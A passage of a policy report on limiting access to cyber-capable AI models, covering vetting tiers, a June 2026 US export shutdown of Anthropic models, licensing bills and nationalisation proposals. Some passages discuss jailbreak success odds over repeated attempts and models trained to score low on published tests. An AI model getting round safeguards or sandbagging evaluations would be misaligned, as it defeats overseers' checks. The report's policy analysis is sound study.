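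In August Anthropic began letting customers use the results of Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Companies on its Enterprise plans can have the model scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than letting users instruct the model, because they can't ask it for an attack. A list of flaws would still be useful to an intruder who had somebody else's code, so the tool needs to restrict customers to scanning their own.

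### What an applicant has to prove

Since 6 October security teams have been able to apply for direct access to Mythos-class models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to break-ins | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
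| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | The same for systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 |

For example, a two-year-old firm with six employees that tests clients' network defences by breaking in would apply for Red Team Access. If it has no recognised accreditation, it must provide a recent redacted report, contract or client reference and show that at least two of its testers hold professional certificates. It must also attest that it carries out background checks, uses phishing-resistant sign-in methods and controls the devices its staff work on.

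Anthropic aims to answer such applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. In the meantime, the firm can use Defense Access if it qualifies. Approval doesn't cover work for clients, which is the firm's whole business, so it has to apply again to offer a managed service. Its clients may then see finished reports but not the model's raw output. This rule is meant to prevent diversion, since one approved firm could otherwise supply any number of unapproved ones.

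Anthropic bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approved users normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion. A rejected firm may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also decides the new application.

Anthropic can check some requirements more easily than others. It can look up an accreditation in a public register, but it relies on the firm's word about background checks. By contrast, inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program visit a laboratory before it may hold anthrax. AppSec Santa (2026), a software security website, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked one morning and approved that afternoon, under an earlier version of the programme. Quick approval helps honest applicants, but a check that takes a few hours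 is better at establishing who people are than what they plan to do.

### Daybreak and the limits on Astra

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, OpenAI started its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added stricter tiers. The current tiers are Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Blue for most defenders. It gives them general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted to their work. Red adds models trained specially for security research and testing.

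Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key for signing in. OpenAI considers the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI introduced the two tiers partly because its ordinary safeguards were hindering cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. A stricter filter stops more attackers but also refuses more legitimate users, as does stricter vetting of buyers.

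The strictest limits apply to GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying the model because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests, Axios reported. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) says this raised new questions about how to release models that can find and exploit unknown flaws. The public was to get Astra with standard safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* promised the model's advanced security functions first to a group of testers and then to defenders through Daybreak Blue. By late November, Blue customers still did not have those functions. They had the same safeguards on Astra as everyone else, and only Red customers had looser ones.

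OpenAI tested Astra with prohibited requests designed to get round its safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59).

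Real attempts aren't independent, and one successful request is rarely enough for a whole attack. More importantly, the attacker would leave about nine refusals on record, and OpenAI could close the account before the tenth attempt. Filters are therefore much more effective when someone monitors them and a banned user can't easily open another account. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its vetting measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

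### Who chose the beneficiaries?

Several of Glasswing's 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested or agreed to invest in Anthropic. Some partners, such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and received a tool their smaller competitors could not get. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Astra's first testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but declined to name them. Fortune also reports that OpenAI sees security services as a critical source of revenue.

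This gives critics good reason to ask whether the companies choose the customers who most need protection or the ones most valuable to the companies themselves. The security researcher Graham Helton, whom Anthropic's filters had blocked, compares the vetting to a bank's checks on its customers. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* he wonders whether Anthropic is worried about safety or about liability for future break-ins. But banks run their checks under public law, while Anthropic and OpenAI largely wrote their own rules.

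Anthropic says it picked organisations whose software everybody else depends on. This argument is persuasive when applied to the makers of operating systems and browsers. Only Microsoft can repair Windows, for example, and the repair protects everyone who installs it. The argument is less persuasive for security vendors, because they sell the benefit to their own customers. Anthropic also accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools, and that an independent body might eventually be best placed to host the work.

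OpenAI has put more emphasis on broad access. *Daybreak securing the world* argues that defenders everywhere need "democratized access", and *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites nonprofits, critical infrastructure organisations and volunteer software maintainers to apply for subsidies. But OpenAI has also restricted its most capable security models. AppSec Santa quotes a TechCrunch headline from April: "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too".

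Shevlane foresaw the complaint about concentrated power and replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules on access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also doubted that publishing a model would share out power, because users could each do as they liked with it but would have no say in what others did. His argument supports restricting access in general, but not letting the seller choose the users. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want regulators to run the tiers of access instead.

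### How long until others catch up?

Restricting one model no longer helps once attackers can get an equivalent elsewhere. Open-weight models are the main concern, because removing their safeguards is cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large open model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, with less than $200 of computing.

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. The second estimate is more relevant here because cybersecurity is the dangerous ability in question. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, it implies that a model with equivalent ability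 would appear between early August and early November 2026.

Neither figure is a forecast for a particular model. The true lag is longer if a developer has trained its model to do well on tests but the model can't match a rival at real work. Real attacks also take computing power and skill. But the next open model may arrive sooner than average, and attackers need only one. Anthropic predicted in June that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards against misuse.

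A competitor can shorten the lag by training a new model on an existing model's answers. Companies try to prevent this by limiting how much each customer can ask and looking for suspicious patterns of use. This copying is easiest for abilities that the public version shows freely. If a model refuses to write code for cyberattacks, a competitor can't learn that skill directly from its answers, but the new model will still pick up general programming skill.

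Theft of a model's weights would be worse than unauthorised use of a hosted model, because the thief would have the whole model, while the company can cut off unauthorised use once it notices. VKTR linked to an article reporting that an unauthorised group had accessed Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after launch. If the report is accurate, limiting the programme to a few users did not keep everyone else out.

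### The encryption precedent

The United States also tried to restrict dangerous software in the 1990s. Until late 1996 it classed strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. The versions they could export easily were weak, typically using a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took about eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's browser by trying keys on many computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so nobody could break the 128-bit version sold in America in this way.

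Strong encryption spread abroad anyway. The programmer Phil Zimmermann released his email encryption program, PGP, in 1991, and it soon left the country over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later exported the program as printed books, which the rules allowed, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. A 1999 survey from George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000.

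In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened, export-grade encryption and that an attacker could force a visitor's browser to use it.

Like encryption programs, AI models have essential lawful uses and are files that can cross a border in minutes, and American rules don't bind foreign developers of either. Fable and Mythos are also a little like Netscape's two versions, although Netscape's export version was less secure for everyone who used it, while Fable is weaker only in restricted fields.

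The main difference is that Mythos is a remote service. Its users depend on Anthropic for every answer, whereas PGP ran on the user's own computer and needed nothing more from Zimmermann. When American export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 for a time in 2026, Anthropic could switch the model off, which nobody could have done to PGP. Encryption was also easier to reproduce. A good programmer could write the software from methods published in academic journals, while training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing. These differences disappear once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

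### What four to seven months gives defenders

If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers and defenders would have gained access at the same time. The restriction gave defenders a head start, and its benefit depends on how much they could repair before attackers obtained an equivalent model.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by June, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing them. Users then have to install the repairs. Suppose the model finds 2,000 flaws at the start, software makers repair 200 at the end of each month, and in each month after a repair is released, half of the computers that still lack it install it. The table shows the share of the original exposure removed by the time attackers get a similar model, counting each flaw on each computer separately.

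| Repairs per month | After four months | After seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 21% | 50% |
| 400 | 43% | 90% |

At 200 repairs a month, four months is enough to repair 800 flaws, or 40% of them, but much of the benefit hasn't reached users by then. Doubling the rate of repair does almost as much good as three more months of restriction. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that funding repairs is as important as secrecy. Anthropic is spending on both, and in August it announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain.

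Repairs can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw and then attack computers that haven't been updated. A restricted model can therefore put people who update slowly at some risk, even while attackers have no access to it.

The lead was also much shorter for organisations that Anthropic admitted later. The next table shows the number of days from each group's admission to the dates four and seven months after 7 April.

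| Who got access | When | Days left of a four-month lead | Days left of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First partners | 7 April | 122 | 214 |
| About 150 more organisations | From 2 June | 66 | 158 |
| Enterprise customers scanning their own code | 21 August | 0 | 78 |
| Security teams applying for direct access | From 6 October | 0 | 32 |

Some of the first partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so their advantage was even larger. An ordinary hospital or local authority would have had little or no time with the model before the equivalent was estimated to arrive. Such organisations would have depended on other people's repairs and on their own staff to install them.

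The same lead is much less useful in biology. Anthropic has a separate verification programme through which life scientists can apply for abilities that the public version blocks. But while a software maker can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, a vaccine against a new virus has to be developed, tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. Even the fastest COVID-19 vaccines took most of a year to reach the public, and nobody can start on a vaccine for a virus that hasn't been identified. A seven-month lead could protect a great deal of software, but it would leave almost everyone as vulnerable to an engineered epidemic as they were before.

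## How far have governments gone towards licensing advanced AI?

Anthropic and OpenAI largely wrote their own rules on who could use their most dangerous models. For 18 days in June 2026, the US government used export laws to take that decision away from Anthropic. Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get permission before releasing a model. China has had a similar rule since 2023, but it covers only services offered to the public and mainly concerns their content.

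### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before letting other trusted partners use it, and officials would help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would use classified tests to decide which models were powerful enough to be covered.

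A May draft had allowed the government 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. The signed order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licence for releasing them. But that clause does not limit what officials can do under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those laws.

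On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to vetted users. Mythos 5 was newer than Mythos Preview, which Project Glasswing's partners had been using since April. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

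Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law firm's article on Mondaq. It could not separate American customers from foreign ones that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had told the company only verbally about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor software flaws that were already known. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that recalling models for problems this small would stop nearly all new releases.

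Officials gave a different account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the jailbreak and that the administration said Anthropic had not responded seriously. One official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also worried that some partners using Mythos had close links to China.

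These concerns call for different remedies. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak with better filters or remove an unreliable partner, but unprepared government networks need time and repairs whatever Anthropic does. Without a written explanation, Anthropic could not know which problem it had to solve to get its models back.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
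| 9 June | Vetted users | The public |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers |
| 30 June | Anthropic could restore access | Anthropic could restore access |

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to the institutions named in an annex to a second letter, including their foreign staff. This in effect gave each institution a buyer licence, but there were no public criteria for getting one, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models four days later.

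### Government influence over later releases

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Semafor describes the partners as government-approved, a stronger claim, because a company can tell officials who its customers are without asking permission to serve them.

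News reports in July went further, saying the White House was choosing who received new models, which the White House denied. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since the executive order already provides for officials and developers to select early partners together. A developer that has seen a competitor's models become unavailable in 90 minutes may also treat an official's suggestion as an instruction.

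Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot check how it picks partners or how a developer that disagrees with the NSA can object. In late September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a separate accord. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely voluntary, with internal and external auditors to assess safety.

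By December 2026 no licensing law had passed. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, but AP found no clear agreement on which ideas should go into legislation. Members also disagree on whether federal rules should replace state ones. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. President Trump could veto any bill the new Congress passes.

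### Is using a model an export?

American export law covers commodities, software and technology. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Giving such information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, called a "deemed export". An export rule could therefore apply to Anthropic sharing information with its own foreign engineers in California.

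Lutnick's letter treated access to Fable 5 as an export, even though the weights stay on Anthropic's computers. When an employee of a Canadian company asks the model to review a contract, for example, only the answer crosses the border.

Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, call this new. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Those opinions are still on its website. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now.

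The government's best argument is probably that a model's answers can themselves be exports. If a model writes a working attack on a power station for someone abroad, the answer may be an export of information that the law controls, just as it would be if an engineer emailed it. Mayer Brown also suggests that the department may have been aiming only at such output. But this argument covers only dangerous answers, so it would not justify requiring a licence to use the model to review a contract.

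Lutnick relied on two powers. The first lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Congress set a process for such controls that involves other agencies and public notice. On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability.

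The second power lets the department require a single company, by letter, to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that a model with strong hacking abilities could pose this risk, but knows of no precedent for using the power against every foreign person in every country.

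Export rules are also a poor fit because they generally exempt publicly available software and information. A company that publishes its model weights may therefore escape controls that apply to a company that keeps its weights on its own computers, even though the company that keeps them has far more control over misuse.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued the US government in Washington. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) describes Legion as a maker of litigation technology. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its product around it. It argued that the directive went beyond what the laws on export controls and emergency powers allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel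 the directive and signalled that it would also seek an injunction.

A week after Legion sued, the government lifted the controls. There appears to be no reported ruling on whether they were lawful. There may never be one, because courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone. The government has used this argument before, in a long dispute over computer files for printing guns. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), it asked the judge to dismiss the case because the agency being sued no longer regulated the files' export. Legion could reply that a court may still decide a case if the government is free to do the same thing again. Lutnick's claim in his second letter that he could adjust the licence requirements later would support that reply.

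### What the bills would require

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, a month after Obernolte signed the letter questioning Lutnick. The bill was pending in a House committee by September (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*) and had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

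The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would license independent organisations that check the largest developers' safety work, but developers would not need a licence to release a model. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as one multiplication) and places more duties on larger developers.

| Developer of a covered model | Main duties |
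|---|---|
| Any size | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years | Also publish a safety plan and have an outside auditor check each year that it follows the plan |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI over three years | Also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safety measures are good enough |

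An auditor could approve a company that faithfully followed a weak plan, but a verifier would have to decide whether the plan itself was adequate. The bill defines an adequate plan as one that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which is hard to judge because nobody can reliably quantify either. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This immunity might persuade more firms to take the work, but it would also give them less to lose from a careless approval. Their main incentive to be careful would be the threat of losing their licence if a model they had checked turned out to be unsafe.

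The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed to the incident in one of a few specified ways, such as helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order only after re-examining the facts. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office adds that the Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order and lift it once the developer met them.

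This is a large improvement on the June letter, but it might not have changed what happened that month, because the June controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order can last longer than that without court review. If the developer asks for a hearing on the day the Secretary issues a provisional order, the Secretary has 30 days to decide. If he then issues no final order, the provisional one lapses seven days later, on day 37. Courts can review the order only after he makes it final, so in this case they never would, unless the developer challenged the constitutionality of the law itself.

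The bill would also make this the only procedure federal officials, including the president, could use to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick cited foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary could do the same and argue that the limit did not apply. Preventing that would probably require Congress to amend the export laws as well.

The newsletter Policy Gradients takes a favourable view of the bill's tiers and emergency power. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, objects that the bill gives a new Commerce office many duties but does little to set it up. The office would have to issue three sets of rules within 180 days, license verifiers and review every incident report.

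The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would go much further. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and halt the development of advanced AI until the department had written its rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)), which would be a true licensing system for models. The bill would also make superintelligence itself illegal, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

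It is hard to tell which systems the department could approve and which the law would ban. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a ban on systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* describes a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Developers can calculate the number of operations in a training run before they start it, but they often learn what a model can do only after training it, when they might already have broken the law.

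| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Access by foreign nationals | Working as a verifier | Deploying advanced AI |
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department | A new Department of AI |
| Threshold | None published | 10²⁶ operations, plus an imminent catastrophic risk for a suspension | The system's abilities |
| Appeal | No published procedure | Hearing, then a federal court in Washington | None in the sponsors' summaries |

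A third bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models the government considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Like the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, it would apply to models that already exist instead of requiring approval first.

Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases. In its June statement it called for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would rule out a repeat of the June letter, but those principles leave open who should make the decision and how dangerous a model must be before its release is blocked. The FRONTIER Act and the Sanders–Casar bill differ on both points, and supporters of either could claim that it meets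 Anthropic's description.

### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution's protection of free speech makes it especially hard for the government to require permission before publication. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the encryption export licences described earlier. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew its decision so that more judges could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before they did.

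It is harder to say whether an AI model is speech, because programmers read source code to learn one another's ideas, but nobody can learn much by reading a model's billions of weights. A model's answers look more like speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Higher courts have yet to settle the question.

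If models count as speech, a licensing law would need strong procedural protections. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and get a prompt decision from a court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would carry the burden of proof at the hearing, but the wait for a court decision could be a problem. A licence based on a model's ability to help with weapons or break into computers would be easier to defend than one based on its opinions.

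The Constitution also limits the reasons for which the government may act. After Anthropic tried to restrict how the military used its models, Trump and his Secretary of War declared the company a security risk to the government's supply chain. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing business with it. Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation in August 2026 and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. "The record is slim," she wrote of the government's evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026)). She also wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check to punish and retaliate", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

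Her ruling is a warning to any official who runs a licensing system, although it was not about export controls. Judges often defer to the government on national security, but they are much less likely to do so if it has produced little evidence against a company it is already in a dispute with.

### China's approval of public services

China's system is the nearest thing to a working licence for AI. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. Under these rules, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the public a chatbot or similar service that could influence public opinion. The regulator calls this "filing", but in practice a company cannot launch until the authorities accept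 the filing. The authorities publish the names of the services that have completed the process, and counted 302 by the end of 2024.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee sets out the tests in detail. It lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and the company must write at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. In a manual check, testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and the model must answer at least 90% acceptably. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

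A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That error rate may be tolerable for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a virus more contagious. An American regulator could copy the use of published tests, though it would need different questions and much higher pass marks.

The Chinese measures also exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. They have not stopped Chinese companies from releasing the weights of some of their best models. The system therefore places much tighter controls on what ordinary people in China can use than on the spread of dangerous capabilities.

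The European Union has not gone as far as China in requiring approval. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks. The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, but the developer does not need its approval beforehand.

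### Would a licensing law be better?

Transformer called the June directive "the worst version" of a licensing system, but it accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, because private companies should not decide what risks society bears. A rule that applied to all developers could also stop them from cutting testing short to get ahead of one another.

Another reason to require approval before release is that published weights cannot be recalled. The June directive worked within hours because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled. The case for prior approval is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. The FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a major change that needs a new risk assessment, but the developer could then go ahead unless the Secretary found an imminent catastrophe.

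A licensing law would not by itself prevent arbitrary decisions, because officials would still have to interpret the threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses a number, 10²⁶ operations, but the Commerce Department could only raise it, even though developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If a dangerous model needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations today and the requirement halves every year, a developer could build its equivalent in two years with 5 × 10²⁵, and neither the reporting duties nor the emergency power would apply.

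Secrecy is harder to avoid than arbitrariness. If the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train their models to score low on them, and attackers would learn which methods worry the government most. This is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the pass mark, the name of the deciding official or how to appeal. China publishes its pass marks and lets companies write the questions. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to publish final orders with sensitive parts removed and to send every order to Congress within three days.

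Licensing can also protect established companies, because much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. A cost of $30 million a year would be 0.3% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion and 30% for one with revenue of $100 million. The FRONTIER Act's tiers would spare the smaller company most of this cost. But the two upper tiers would cover only companies with both high revenue and high spending, so an independent laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would not need an auditor or a verifier.

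The June directive hurt an established company and helped its rivals, which could keep selling while Anthropic's best models were switched off. Some customers gained a clearer advantage. For the last four days of the controls, the institutions on Lutnick's list could use Mythos 5 to search their software for flaws, while their competitors could not. Semafor reports that European officials and other American allies were frustrated that their access now depended so much on decisions in Washington.

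## What would a single licensed AI provider look like?

No country has given one body the exclusive right to build frontier models, and none of the bills before Congress would do so. Most plans for a single provider come from researchers who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The plans differ in who would own the provider and how much of the AI industry it would control.

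| Design | Owner | What it alone does | Customers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalised developer | One government | Trains and sells frontier models | Anyone the government allows | Legislature and courts |
| Allied partnership | The US, its allies and private companies | Trains frontier models, because it gets the newest chips | Users in member countries, directly or through licensed bodies | Allies can object or leave |
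| "Intelsat for AGI" | Member countries and investors, with 52% for the US | Trains models above a size limit | Members, and other countries that keep the rules | Two-thirds votes on major decisions |
| Sole trainer | Public or private | Trains base models and tests them for catastrophic risks | Competing companies that adapt and sell the models | A ban on all other business |

### Buying or seizing the companies

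A government could create a sole provider by buying and merging the leading AI companies, but the price would be enormous. OpenAI alone is seeking funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers nationalisation very unlikely in the United States, partly because of the cost and partly because the government has for decades had little interest or experience in running large enterprises.

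The journalist Spencer Ackerman would nationalize the AI companies without compensating their owners. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argues that a few rich owners shouldn't be allowed to keep control of a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he wanted a bailout, so he republished the column with a new introduction, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), to make clear that the owners should get nothing. He cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That risk is a good reason to give somebody outside the companies power over them, but a weaker reason for public ownership, since a regulator that could halt training would also have such power.

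Confiscating the AI companies would probably fail in court. Ackerman suggests using the Defense Production Act to take them, but Belfield points out that this law mainly makes companies fill government orders first. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress.

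Partial ownership has more political support. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI*, 2026). A month later, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting 5% stakes in the leading companies. Bernie Sanders wants 50%. Trump has since pointed to the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, which did not include a board seat.

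A small stake of that kind would give the government a financial interest in AI sales, as China's government has in cigarette sales, without creating a sole provider or giving the government control of one. If OpenAI is worth $1.4 trillion, a safety rule that cut its value by a tenth would cost a government with a 5% stake $7 billion, and one with a 50% stake $70 billion.

A "golden share" can give a government a veto with little or no claim on the profits. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim reports proposals for golden shares that governments could use when AI threatens public safety. He also describes calls to copy the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company that David Lilienthal was running when he worked on the 1946 plan for nuclear energy. This would give the government a larger role in managing computing capacity, electricity and data, as well as AI models for sensitive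 work such as codebreaking.

In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright government ownership of AI, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and equity stakes or profit-sharing, which he calls "soft". He argues that markets show which ideas work by letting many firms try them, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with the risks through broad taxes and general regulation.

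Thierer's argument is strong against merging every developer, because nobody knows which line of research will succeed, but weaker against a small non-voting stake, which wouldn't require officials to choose anything. Trial and error also works best when the firm that makes the error suffers the harm, and an engineered epidemic would mostly hurt other people.

### A partnership of allies

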